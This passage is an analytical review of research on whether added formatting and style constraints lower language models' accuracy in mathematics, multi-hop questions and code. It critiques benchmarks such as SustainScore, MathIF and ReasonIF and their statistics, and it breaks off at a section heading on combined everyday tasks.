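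In one GSM8K problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic, and the task is to find how many they have in total. The constraints required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to avoid the word "metal", write at least 18 full sentences, work out each person's number before adding them up, and use clear headings. It correctly found that Monic has 36 crabs and Rani has 46, but then wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 = 86, when the answer is 122. It added a section to verify its answer, but checked only the differences between the three numbers and not the sum.

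The researchers read 200 of the extracted constraints and found that 195 (97.5%) matched the solution they came from. At that rate, all five constraints in a prompt would match with probability $0.975^5$, or 88%, so about one prompt in eight would contain a constraint the first solution hadn't met.

### How much accuracy the models kept

The tests used 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining two or more facts) and just over 300 programming problems. The table gives SustainScores for six of the models. The second column shows the percentage of IFEval's constraints that each model satisfied, and the last shows how many of the programming problems each model solved before the researchers added any constraints.

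| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-hop | Code | Code without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 77.1 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 43.3 |

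Claude had the best average across the three domains. The most striking case was GPT-4.1 mini, which did well on IFEval and solved as many programming problems as Claude, but failed almost half of those problems when the prompt included constraints. Its separate IFEval and programming scores would not have predicted this drop.

Five of the six leading models in the paper solved exactly 77.1% of the programming problems, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They may all have reached a ceiling, for example because the test programs for the remaining problems rejected every solution. A mistake in the records is also possible. The paper reports 319 programming problems, but its two listed sources supply 164 and 150, a total of 314. A few miscounted problems can't explain the gap between Claude's 92.6% and GPT-4.1 mini's 50.8%, but the code results need an independent rerun more than the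 others do.

### Would any rewording do the same?

Adding constraints also makes a prompt longer and changes its wording. To see how much this mattered, Qi and colleagues had a language model expand each mathematics problem to about the length of the constrained prompt without adding information. They then tested six models, each on the problems it had originally solved.

| Model | Longer paraphrase | Five constraints | Extra loss from constraints | Share of loss already present with paraphrase |
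|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 | 70% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 | 21% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 | 52% |

The researchers call the drop from paraphrasing negligible, which seems inconsistent with these numbers. Qwen2.5 14B failed 6.8% of its solved problems when they were reworded and 9.7% when constraints were added, so the constraints added only 2.9 points, or about 21 of its 733 problems. At the other extreme, GLM-Z1 lost 8 points more with constraints than with the paraphrase. Every model did worse with constraints than with the paraphrase, so there probably is some interference, but it lowers accuracy by about 3 to 8 points, rather than the 9 to 14 implied by the SustainScores.

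The control did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's 96.7% in mathematics is higher than five of these six models reached with a paraphrase, so rewording alone could explain its entire drop in accuracy.

The paper reports a paraphrase control only for mathematics, although its instructions for the paraphrasing model include rules for multi-hop questions. The losses were much larger on multi-hop questions and code. Without a control for code, we don't know how much of GPT-4.1 mini's large drop in accuracy there would have happened without the constraint.

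Changing the layout of the constrained prompt made a large difference to some models. With the constraints before the problem, Nemotron kept 94.6%, about a point less than with the paraphrase. GLM-Z1's score fell from 89.9% to 77.9% with a template containing instructions to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints. None of the three alternative layouts helped every model.

### Why keeping only solved problems exaggerates the loss

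A paraphrase can lower the score even if it makes the problems no harder on average. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 differently worded prompts for each benchmark. On MATH, average accuracy was stable across the wordings. But when people checked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 of the questions, they found that whether the model was right depended on the wording for 16 of them (32%).

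A change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. SustainScore starts with only right answers, so it counts every loss and no gains. Leaving out the gains can make a large difference. In experiments on output formats by Lee and colleagues, open models got wrong about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in ordinary text when the prompt requested a format such as JSON. Yet their overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points.

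These models averaged roughly 61% in ordinary text, so losing 24% of their right answers would lower their accuracy by about 15 points. For the net loss to be 4 points, they must have gained about 11 points on questions they had previously missed. Some of those gains were probably lucky guesses, since two of the three benchmarks were multiple-choice. A measure built like SustainScore would have given these models about 76%, which many readers would take to mean that accuracy had fallen by a quarter.

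The same arithmetic gives a range for the real change in accuracy in the SustainScore experiments. Claude originally answered 45.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly and still got 85% of those right with the constrained prompts, a loss of 6.8 points. If the constrained prompts also led it to the right answer on about one in eight of the questions it had missed, its overall accuracy would not have changed. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on code did fall with the constrained prompts, whatever the reason, because its loss was too large to cancel out this way. Even if it had solved every programming problem it had failed at first, its accuracy would have dropped from 77.1% to 62.1%.

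Qi and colleagues could have reported the gains by running all the problems with constraints. But a model's failed attempts don't provide suitable constraints, because matching the style and method of a wrong solution might make the right one harder to reach. For the problems it failed, it might be fairer to take constraints from another model's correct solution.

### One constraint or five

If each constraint caused its own separate failures, five should cause far more failures than one. Qi and colleagues also tested each constraint type alone on the 15 smaller models (up to 72 billion parameters). The table compares these results with the same models' average with all five together, and with the product of the five separate rates.

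| Domain | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 57 |
| Multi-hop | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 68.4 | 22 |
| Code | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 63.9 | 33 |

In mathematics, a single length constraint lowered accuracy almost as much as all five types together, so the failures must overlap heavily. The simplest explanation is that each model only just solves some problems, and almost any change to the prompt makes it fail some of them. The paraphrase results fit this explanation well.

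In code, by contrast, keywords and length limits caused much larger losses than the other types, so what the constraint requires seems to matter there. A required word can go almost anywhere in an essay, but in a program it may have to be part of a name that other code relies on.

Another experiment gave eight models mathematics problems and required each response to include between 1 and 16 keywords. The models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved 84% of the problems. Accuracy fell mostly over the first five keywords and changed little after that. A test that checked only the keywords would have missed the wrong answers. If the 94% is the share of responses containing every keyword, then between 78% and 84% of responses were both correct and compliant.

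The main SustainScore has the opposite flaw, since $J_x$ checks only whether the model solved the problem. A model that ignored every constraint and repeated its first solution would score 100%. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, a model trained for mathematics, satisfied only 52.8% of IFEval's constraints but kept 95.8% of its mathematics accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B, which starts from the same base model, satisfied 87.4% and kept 92.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero may be more robust, or it may just ignore constraints more often. Reporting compliance alongside SustainScore in the main results would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

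### Are the failures wrong answers or wrong formats?

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed responses and sorted them into two kinds. In a reasoning error, such as the crab sum, the model gets the problem wrong. In an output-specification error, the core of the solution is right but the response breaks a requirement of the original task, perhaps by leaving out a unit or an edge case.

The researchers then used a language model to sort the mathematics failures of eight models. A failure counted as an output-specification error if the language model judged the answer correct. Models that answer directly made more reasoning errors, while those that write a long chain of thought often made output-specification errors. According to the paper, many of these came from formatting mismatches that made the scoring program reject a correct solution.

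Such a rejection isn't evidence that the model got worse at mathematics. The crab prompt, for example, told the model to put its final answer after four hash signs. A model that answered 122 without them would have failed only to follow an instruction. That result would be better described as new instructions making a model worse at following old ones.

The size of this problem depends on the scoring program. Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring greatly exaggerated models' sensitivity to wording on several benchmarks. But on MATH, where their program recognised equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as a judging model's. Qi and colleagues already had a judge's verdicts for eight models, so they could have published a second SustainScore for mathematics based on those verdicts.

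For code, the distinction is less clear. One prompt asked for a C function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, which takes four numbers and checks whether two intervals overlap. A constraint required the function or variable names to include "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash got the logic right but renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. Any program that called it by the original name would fail, so this is a real failure for the user.

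However, it is a poor example of a constraint that should make no difference. The prompt had already fixed the names of the function and its four inputs, and none of them contains "close". To obey both instructions, Gemini would have had to add a variable that a one-line solution doesn't need. Perhaps its first solution had such a variable, or the extraction program picked up "closed" from a comment, since the problem is about closed intervals. If cases like this are common, they could explain why keyword constraints lowered accuracy the most in code.

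Some failures may also be unfinished responses. The researchers allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response, and a constraint can lengthen both the reasoning and the final answer. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems in ordinary text and only 52.5% when it had to fill in a detailed JSON template. But 49% of the JSON responses were cut off at a limit of 2,048 tokens. With 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0%, so the limit caused most of the drop.

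The same paper shows that a format can interfere with accuracy even when responses don't run out of space, as none of GPT-4o mini's did. The model's accuracy fell from 62.3% with a short prompt to 53.7% with long instructions in ordinary prose, and to 34.3% with a JSON template that required the same analysis. The longer prompt explains about a third of the loss, and the format explains the rest. This comparison includes problems that the model failed at first, so gains on those could offset losses on others.

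### Do constraints take attention away from the problem?

Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they attend too much to the constraints. When a model produces a token, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the calculation. To measure attention to the constraints, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention, then divided the constraint tokens' share of that set by their share of the whole text. If constraints make up 10% of the text and 20% of the set, the score is 2.

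Across seven models working on mathematics problems, this score was higher in failed responses than in successful ones at most points, and the gap widened towards the end. This correlation doesn't show that attention to the constraints causes failure. A model might return to the constraints because it is already struggling with the problem. Length could matter too, because the constraints become a smaller share of the text as a response grows, so the same amount of attention to them produces a higher score.

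Kang and Kim's steering experiments come closer to a causal test, since two of the methods that gave a formatting instruction more weight inside the model sharply cut its accuracy. But those methods add this weight artificially, and nobody has yet shown that the ordinary constraints in SustainScore lower accuracy in the same way. Researchers could test this by reducing the model's attention to the constraints in the failed cases and checking whether it answers correctly again.

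### Comparisons that include every question

Other studies avoid the bias towards losses by comparing accuracy on all questions, as MathIF also allows. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that adding formatting instructions lowered MMLU accuracy by 6 to 10 points in every model tested. A DeepSeek model fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. The paper also attributes a drop from 93% to 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini to interference, but the 93% is for single GSM8K problems and the 27% is for chains of three with a formatting constraint. Getting three problems right is harder than getting one right even without the constraint, so the drop doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

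*SciMIF* makes a similar comparison with harder questions and newer models. It adds scientific constraints and general ones, such as a required number of decimal places, to 2,527 questions from chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics. A program checked that the original answer was still valid, and two people reviewed each question, revising 884. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 397B were generally more accurate on the original questions than on the versions with added constraints. The paper shows the differences only in a chart, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

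The objection about formats applies less to this scoring, because a separate model judged whether each answer was scientifically correct and ignored broken constraints unless they changed the meaning. Even so, fewer than 30% of responses from any model in this analysis were both correct and fully compliant. About 20% were correct but broke at least one constraint.

*SciMIF* has no paraphrase control, and its constraints are not ones the models had already met. Some require extra work, such as applying a named formula or following set steps. Others can make a solution confusing. One physics problem uses *R* for the resistance the model must find and *r* for the internal resistance of the power source, then requires the whole response to be in lower case. The model solved the problem correctly but failed the constraint because it kept capital letters in its equations. If it had obeyed, both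 resistances would have had the same symbol.

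## Does training a model to reason make it worse at following instructions?

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with one right answer, and often reward little besides getting that answer. A model trained this way could get better at mathematics while learning to ignore the prompt's other instructions. Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test this in May 2025. They found that models often failed to follow instructions, and concluded that reasoning and instruction following trade off against each other. Their evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it looks, and some later training methods have raised instruction-following scores with little loss in reasoning.

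### How reasoning models did on MathIF

MathIF's 420 problems range from GSM8K's school arithmetic to problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The 15 constraints include word limits, no commas, a reply entirely in another language and a fixed closing phrase. Fu and colleagues ran 23 open reasoning models on the problems with and without the constraints. In the table, full compliance means following every constraint in the prompt.

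| Model | Full compliance | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 | −10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 | −4% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 | −24% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 59.8 | 36.4 | −39% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 | −40% |
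| s1-32B | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 | −3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 | +3% |

The best model, Qwen3-14B, complied fully in only 50.71% of its outputs. The R1-Distill models are smaller models fine-tuned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Two of them lost about 40% of their accuracy under constraints, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B lost 3–4%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on long chains of thought makes models more fragile than reinforcement learning does, and Qi and colleagues report the same tendency in their SustainScore results. There are exceptions. s1-32B had only fine-tuning and its accuracy fell 3%, though it may have kept its accuracy partly by ignoring the constraints. DeepScaleR 1.5B had reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell 38%.

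MathIF has no control that rewords problems without adding constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems, models failed 2–7% of those they had solved before, so a fall of 3–4% may have little to do with constraints. Falls of 24–40% are much too large to come from rewording alone. Exact matching could account for part of these larger falls, for example if an all-capitals constraint turns the correct answer 2x into 2X, which is then marked wrong.

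Oddly, Qwen3-14B followed every constraint more often when given three (47.9%) than when given two (40.7%). Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help models follow each one. A simpler explanation is that the sets of three, which come from only 15 fixed combinations, happened to contain easier constraints.

### Do models sacrifice one goal for the other?

Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of four models by whether the answer was right and whether it followed every constraint. Outputs that met both criteria were rarer than either those that were right but broke a constraint or those that followed every constraint but were wrong. The researchers infer that models often trade correctness for compliance, or the reverse.

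But the same pattern appears without any sacrifice if both success rates are low. With $p$ for the share of right answers and $q$ for full compliance, as before, independence gives

$$pq < p(1-q) \text{ when } q < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad pq < (1-p)q \text{ when } p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Three of the four models have both rates below one half. The last three columns give the percentages we would expect from independence alone.

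| Model | Right | Compliant | Both | Right only | Compliant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 9.0 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 17.1 | 5.4 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.4 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 14.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 51.9 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 44.9 | 6.5 |

If getting the right answer and following the instructions were independent for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, slightly more outputs would do both than would only follow the instructions. The expected difference is about two outputs in 420, so finding the reverse would be very weak evidence against independence.

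A better test is whether right answers comply with instructions less often than wrong ones. *SciMIF* made that comparison on scientific questions and found that right answers complied slightly more often in five of six models. On MathIF, an evaluator would also have to compare problems of similar difficulty, because hard problems lower both accuracy and compliance, which could hide a real trade-off between the two. Qwen3-32B, for example, complied fully on 73% of the GSM8K problems but only 18% of the AIME problems.

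Comparing the models with one another gives no sign of a trade-off either. Across all 23, accuracy without constraints and full compliance have a correlation of about 0.77, so the models that were better at mathematics were generally better at following instructions. Larger models tend to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that learning mathematics improves instruction following.

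### What happens when the same model gets more reasoning training?

Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen 2.5 models. They fine-tuned each one on about 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, or did both in sequence. In a final variant, the model also received a small extra reward for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. The table shows two of the models. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks without added constraints.

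| Training | Qwen2.5-7B compliance | Qwen2.5-7B maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B compliance | Qwen2.5-Math-7B maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 7.6 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement only | 10.5 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 32.6 |
| Reinforcement with format bonus | 14.5 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 32.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B complied with 67 prompts before fine-tuning and 33 after. The other three models never lost more than nine prompts out of 420, but they had complied with few to begin with. When the reward included a format bonus of only a tenth of a point, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its original compliance and still improved considerably at mathematics. This suggests that the loss depends on the details of the reward.

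Models that started out good at following instructions got much worse at it after fine-tuning on reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct followed every instruction in 90.4% of IFEval's prompts, against 78.7% for the version fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, scored 58.0%. Reasoning may not be the cause, because any narrow fine-tuning can make a model forget other skills, and these comparisons include no model that was fine-tuned the same amount on something else.

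### Does longer reasoning make models forget the constraints?

Fu and colleagues propose that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the constraint and the final answer. When they sorted outputs by reasoning length, compliance fell as length increased in all three models they show. But harder problems need longer reasoning, and some of the longest outputs may have hit the 16,384-token limit before reaching an answer.

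Two experiments changed the length of the reasoning directly. In the first, researchers inserted the word "Wait" whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning. On GSM8K problems, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as the number of insertions rose from two to eight. This is better evidence because the problems stayed the same, though a model forced past its natural stopping point may behave differently from one that needs the extra steps.

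In the second experiment, the researchers gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward.

| Length limit in training | Full compliance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

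Compliance fell from 80 prompts at the shortest token limit to 60 at the longest. But with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained four points in mathematics and complied on only one prompt fewer than before the training, even though nothing in the reward encouraged it to follow constraints.

If the distance between the constraint and the answer is the problem, repeating the constraint just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and the constraint at the end of the model's reasoning, then let it answer. Qwen3-32B's full compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

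They present this as another case of the trade-off, but a user who needs both may well be better off. For Qwen3-32B, multiplying the two rates gives an expected joint success rate of 31% without the repetition and 38% with it. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same calculation gives a small loss, from 5.4% to 4.8%. The true figures could be quite different, since Qwen3-32B's scores are consistent with any joint success rate from 14% to 44% without the repetition and from 23% to 59% with it.

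### Turning reasoning on and off

Training changes many things about a model at once, so comparing one model's responses with and without reasoning isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that tested renamed answers) made this comparison by prompting models to think through the constraints before answering. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another.

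Reasoning lowered every model's ComplexBench score and all but one model's IFEval score. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The differences were also small with built-in reasoning. Claude's thinking mode scored 90.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning prompt also told models to label their thinking and their answer, so some of the weaker models' losses may come from having to follow an extra format.

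Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning sometimes helped. For example, one prompt asked for the name of a new fashion company in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the repetition when it answered directly but included it when it reasoned. In other cases, reasoning led models to focus on the content and break a simple word limit, or to add something helpful but forbidden, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

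They also found that, after reasoning, models usually paid less attention to the constraints while writing an answer, especially when reasoning had made compliance worse. Qi and colleagues found *more* attention to constraints in failed responses, but they counted wrong answers as failures, not broken constraints. Both findings could be true if attention to one part of the task leaves less for the other.

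For each model, the amount of reasoning correlated only weakly with its effect on compliance (between −0.18 and 0.15). Li and colleagues compared each response with the same model's direct answer to the same prompt, so difficulty is less likely to distort their result than it is to distort Fu and colleagues' result, which relied on sorting by length. But IFEval's requests seldom need the thousands of tokens that a competition problem does.

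Having a model review and revise its answer in a second pass worked better than only having it reason first. With this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1% on IFEval, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.3%, up from 63.6% without reasoning. But it often lowered scores on the harder ComplexBench.

Other researchers have found that step-by-step prompting helps. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised GPT-4o's instruction-following score from 74.3 to 78.4 and its reasoning score from 88.7 to 90.0. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why results differ. When told to think about instructions, untrained models often just paraphrase them without producing a plan. The paper uses reinforcement learning that rewards each satisfied constraint and filters out shallow reasoning.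 A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 11.74% and performed about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Planning and precision

The effect of reasoning also depends on the constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models, whose thinking can be turned on or off without changing the model. Thinking lowered prompt-level accuracy on IFEval by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10–20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The 14B model passed 4.8% of prompts only with thinking on and 5.4% only with it off. Some of these changes between pass and fail might have happened with any small edit to the prompt.

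Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups:

- *Planning* covers five types that involve counting or organising the whole response, such as word counts and letter counts. Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points.
- *Precision* covers nine types where one small slip means failure, such as all capitals, no commas or an exact closing phrase. Thinking lowered compliance by 8.5 points.
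- *Neutral* covers the other 11 types, where thinking had no consistent effect.

The split is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing which constraints thinking had helped or hurt. A fairer test applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. In all four, thinking raised compliance with planning constraints by 11 to 20 points and lowered compliance with precision constraints by 5 to 10. Their overall accuracy, unlike Qwen3's, stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points.

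This matters for MathIF because seven of its 15 constraints are precision types and only two are planning types. Reasoning models might have scored considerably higher on a benchmark with more word-count constraints and fewer bans on commas.

Longer answers could explain some of the precision losses, since each extra sentence is another chance to use a comma. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. But this filter can remove genuine failures. For example, if a model doesn't repeat the request as instructed, its answer will be shorter, and the filter may drop the pair.

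In another experiment, Senthil Kumar tested where the differences arise inside the model by taking constraints that a Qwen3 model met in one mode but not the other, and copying parts of its internal calculations from the successful run into the failed one. The copied parts came only from when the model was reading the prompt, before it wrote anything. At least one such change repaired the failure in 52% of precision cases but only 31% of planning cases. This fits the idea that the written reasoning itself helps with planning constraints, but the precision and planning failures occurred in opposite modes, and there were only 59 planning cases.

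### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for instance to keep private details out of the reasoning or to make it easier to audit. Following these instructions is separate from following instructions about the answer, since a model can ignore them and still give a correct answer in the required form. In an example from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the task was to compute 10 + 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 answered 15, but its reasoning began by discussing the limit and went well over it.

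Their benchmark pairs 300 mathematics and science questions with six kinds of instruction, including a required language, a word limit, JSON and all capitals. On average, the six open models tested followed the instruction in their reasoning 15.6% of the time. When the researchers applied the same instructions to an explanation in the main response, the average was 57.3%. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in JSON or all capitals.

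Low scores for following instructions during reasoning are weak evidence of how well a model follows IFEval-style instructions in its answers. Developers generally train models to format their answers but rarely to format their reasoning, so a model may never have learned that instructions apply there too. The models followed instructions more often on datasets where they were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.78, but each model's correlation was calculated from only five datasets.

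Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on versions of its own reasoning that they had edited to follow instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More of this training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, because the training prompts were quite unlike the test questions.

### Can training improve both?

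If models get worse at following instructions because their training rewards only right answers, adding rewards for meeting constraints should help them recover. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tried this without a stronger model as teacher or judge. They built instructions that add one constraint at a time, up to five. Programs checked the constraints that could be verified exactly. For style and tone, the researchers trained a small grader on the model's own responses, counting a response as a success if the instruction had included the constraint and as a failure if it hadn't. They also mixed in about 6,400 mathematics and science questions and rewarded the model for right answers.

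| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The average stayed the same because gains on easier tests offset losses on the two AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, improved from 73.9 to 83.9 on IFEval and from 32.8 to 35.3 on average across the six other tests, but fell from 55.1 to 52.7 on FollowBench. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports further instruction-following gains from self-supervised reinforcement learning, both for models distilled from R1 and for ordinary ones.

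These results are good evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two scores. They are weaker evidence about tasks that need both abilities, because Ren and colleagues trained and tested the two abilities on separate prompts.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) measured instruction following and accuracy on the same prompts and found that accuracy fell sharply as instruction following improved. It fine-tuned models to follow instructions in their reasoning, using solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that another model had rewritten. It used one set of trained weights for the reasoning and another for the final answer. On MathIF without the GSM8K problems, the share of constraints that Qwen3-8B met in its final answers rose from 60% to 76%, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 23%. The paper describes the trade-off as inherent, but says that its small training set, of at most 3,000 examples,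 probably made the loss worse.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that copying another model's reasoning is a large part of the problem. The experiment started from Qwen3-32B's own attempts at ReasonIF-style prompts. An editing program or model found the first place where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced a word or two. For example, if the model should have been reasoning in Chinese but started in English, the editor changed the opening and let the model continue from there. Training then targeted only the edited words, which averaged fewer than two tokens per edit.

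| Training for Qwen3-32B | Compliance in reasoning | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's full responses | 92 | 43 |
| Imitating its own corrected responses in full | 40 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 60 |
| Learning only from edits, updated during training | 97 | 59 |

Imitating GPT-5 produced good compliance but lowered accuracy on olympiad problems by 18 points. Learning from small edits produced slightly better compliance and lowered accuracy by only two points. The researchers removed the reasoning instructions before measuring accuracy, so the 59% score shows that the model kept its mathematical ability, but not that it can use that ability while reasoning in capitals or JSON.

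Yakovleva and colleagues also used the method to teach the model to draft an answer, check it against the constraints and revise it. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of a type seen in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. For unseen types, it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be due to chance. The model was weakest at checking, as it noticed and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

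## Do models also fail when easy tasks are combined without formatting rules?

Most of the composed tasks so far included a rule about the form of the output. A model may do badly on them because of that rule, or because it is bad at doing any two things at once. Tasks that combine two ordinary questions help to separate these explanations.

### Two easy steps

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 260 everyday problems for *AgentCoMa*, each requiring one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. In one problem, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the task is to work out how many items must go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones belong there. The answer is 5, counting the drill, the cords and the leaf blower.

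The researchers also wrote a separate question for each step. In the common-sense version, the model sees no numbers and has to say which items go into the cabinet. In the arithmetic version, the question names the three kinds of item, and the model has to say how many such items there are. A program checks only the final number in both the arithmetic version and the full problem, so formatting errors should affect the two about equally.

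They tested 61 open-weight models on 180 of the problems. The median model solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases but solved only 42% of the full problems. The table shows results for six models and the human volunteers.

| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both, separately | Full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| GeneralReasoner 4B | 82.2 | 87.8 | 73.9 | 36.7 |
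| Qwen3 14B | 93.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 95.6 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 62.2 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Humans | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Error accumulation can't account for these results. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score on the full problems, but multiplying its success rates on the two separate steps gives 90%, 17 points more than it achieved. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. The 45 human participants, who had no special expertise and no calculators, did slightly better on the full problems than on the separate steps. Different people answered each version of a problem, so the human figures are less directly comparable, but they show that the full problems aren't especially confusing.

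The researchers also ran a preliminary test of eight OpenAI and Gemini models, which scored between 28% and 72% on the full problems. One scored 94% and 98% on the separate steps but only 67% on the full problems. Four models scored 13 to 30 points below the product of their separate rates, three scored 3 to 7 points below it, and one scored 13 points above it. The OpenAI models were tested on an early set of only 60 problems, so a 7-point difference is about four problems. The results suggest that some commercial models had the same weakness, but they're too rough to rank the models.

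### What goes wrong in the full problem?

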